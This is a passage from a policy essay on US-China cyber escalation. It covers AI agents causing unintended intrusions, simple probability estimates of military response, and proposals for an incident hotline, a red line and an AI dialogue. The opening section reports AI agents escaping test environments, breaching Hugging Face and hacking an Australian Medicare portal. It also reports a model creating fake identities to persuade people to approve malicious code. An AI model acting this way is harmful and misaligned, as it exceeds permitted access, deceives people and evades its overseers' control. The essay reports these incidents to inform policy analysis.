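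All four scenarios assume that some government chose to attack, or at least to break in. In 2026, AI companies disclosed intrusions that no government or company seems to have intended. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before its models exploited security flaws, got out of their test environments and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that, in another case, an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

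The best-documented case is from Australia. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and hacked its way in. Information Age has reconstructed what happened next from documents that a minister released to parliament:

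- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, almost two months later.
- On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips, where nobody noticed the message for about a day and a half.
- The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

The agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings, created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept access. But a spy who wanted to come back later might well begin by checking whether the server would accept a file.

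Australia responded with a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised how OpenAI had handled the incident. This response was very mild, but Australia is a close American ally and had the company's own explanation.

If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese investigators could have traced the intrusion to an American company's computers within days. Nobody in Washington could have told them it was an accident, because OpenAI apparently didn't know about it until August. Beijing would reasonably have suspected the NSA. Judging by the past, it would then have protested and published a technical report, so an accident like this one probably wouldn't be dangerous by itself. But if an American AI agent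 accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network during a crisis over Taiwan, three months would be far too long to wait for the truth.

Accidents like these also give governments a new excuse for deliberate intrusions. If American companies can lose track of their AI agents, so can Chinese ones. The next time Washington finds an intruder in a water utility, Beijing could say that an agent escaped, and that might be true.

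### What ten peaceful cases can prove

The public record also sets very loose mathematical limits on these forecasts. None of the following ten cases since 2015, in which hackers spied or gained access, led to a military response: the OPM theft, Equifax, Microsoft Exchange, Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon, the Treasury breach, QTFY's hacking, the Artex breaches, and the intrusions China alleged at Northwestern Polytechnical University and the National Time Service Center.

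Suppose that each case had the same probability *p* of leading to force, and that the cases didn't influence each other. The probability that all ten would pass without force is then (1 − *p*)^10. If *p* were 50 per cent, that would happen about once in a thousand tries, so such a high figure is very hard to believe. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of *p* at which ten peaceful cases in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance:

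(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So the ten cases alone can't rule out a risk of up to about 26 per cent that any given intrusion leads to force. The real risk for ordinary espionage is surely far lower, because the officials who described their debates never mentioned anyone proposing force. That confidence comes mostly from knowing how governments reasoned rather than from the number of cases.

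| What is counted | Cases | Upper limit on the risk per case |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage and access, as above | 10 | About 26% |
| The same cases, if they amount to only five independent ones | 5 | About 45% |
| Chinese campaigns on the Congressional Research Service's list | 15 | About 18% |
| Destructive attacks between the two countries | 0 | None |

The lower effective number may be more realistic, because the same few leaders made many of the decisions, and the Treasury breach and Salt Typhoon overlapped in time. The cases also differ, since an intrusion at Equifax presumably carried different risks from one at a power company.

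With no destructive attacks to count, the formula becomes (1 − *p*)^0, which equals 1 whatever *p* is, so the record is compatible with any risk from zero to certainty. Using the six damaging attacks on other countries or by other culprits, from Stuxnet to Albania, would give a limit of about 39 per cent, since none is known to have drawn a military response. But that calculation leaves out Israel's strike on Hamas's hackers, and none of the six attacks is known to have killed anyone.

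AI raises the chance of a military response by increasing the number of intrusions. If each intrusion had a 1 per cent chance of provoking one, the chance of at least one military response would be about 10 per cent over ten intrusions and about 63 per cent over a hundred. These figures probably overstate the danger, because governments get used to frequent intrusions and most would be too minor to reach a president. Still, a risk that seems negligible for one intrusion can become significant over hundreds.

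### A hotline, a red line and a dialogue

In September 2026 American officials proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). By the end of Xi's visit that month, both governments had agreed to a communication channel for such incidents, which would be a broader version of the 2015 law-enforcement hotline.

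A channel like this would help most with an intrusion that nobody ordered. Washington could tell Beijing that an American company had lost control of an AI agent, ideally before Chinese investigators found it. But the two governments haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or which incidents they would report, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

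Governments also can't report intrusions they don't know about. In the Medicare case, a hotline between Washington and Canberra would have been useless until OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records. So the channel needs a domestic rule that makes AI companies tell their own government about intrusions within days.

The channel would help less with a deadly accident. If a Chinese military agent tripped a breaker in Ohio, Beijing would have to admit that its hackers were in the American grid, which it has denied for years, in order to explain what happened. It might make a vague remark, as Wang Lei did in Geneva, but that wouldn't be much use to a president who needed a clear answer that night.

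Vish wants Washington to announce that it will no longer tolerate hackers in infrastructure systems that have no espionage value and could only be useful for harming civilians. Under her rule, "mere presence is enough", so officials wouldn't have to prove what the hackers intended. This is an advantage because much of the Volt Typhoon case rests on inference. All UN members, including China, have endorsed a norm against deliberately harming civilian infrastructure in peacetime, and her rule would extend it to preparing to do so.

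By her account, Biden warned Russia in 2021 of consequences if it kept sheltering ransomware gangs, but the war in Ukraine soon took priority and the penalties never came. Ransomware attacks had surged again by 2023. She therefore wants Washington to prepare penalties in advance and use them regardless of what else is happening between it and Beijing. Her examples include enforcing the ban on goods made with Uyghur forced labour more strictly and trying harder to intercept sanctioned oil bound for China.

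The proposal has three problems. American military hackers plant code in foreign systems too, and Trump has more or less said so, which makes it hard for Washington to call the practice intolerable. An administration that shelved sanctions on the MSS to protect a truce also seems unlikely to penalise China "regardless of other dynamics". And stopping oil tankers at sea is closer to a military confrontation than anything Washington is known to have done in response to an intrusion.

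A red line that ignores intent would also treat an intrusion by a Chinese start-up's runaway AI agent the same way as Volt Typhoon, and the United States would be just as guilty if an American agent got into a Chinese waterworks. The red line would probably work better with an exception for intrusions that a government reports promptly and helps to clean up, which would also give both governments a reason to use the new channel.

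China announced the AI dialogue after the May 2026 summit in Beijing without giving a date, and CSIS noted soon afterwards that Washington had issued no similar statement. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project saw an "uncertain promise" in the new channels. Both governments confirmed the dialogue in September, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would be in November. The two governments still use different terms. The White House says both sides chose "super intelligence", while the Chinese announcement says "AI".

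Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the talks to cover safety checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary didn't mention either. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

The dialogue would help most with sabotage between AI projects. A government is more likely to attack a rival's laboratory if it imagines the worst about what is inside, and regular talks could correct some false alarms. They could also help with a deadly outage if both governments agreed that people, not software, must decide who was responsible and how to respond. But neither government will want to reveal how close it is to a breakthrough, and detailed information about a data centre would also help a saboteur.
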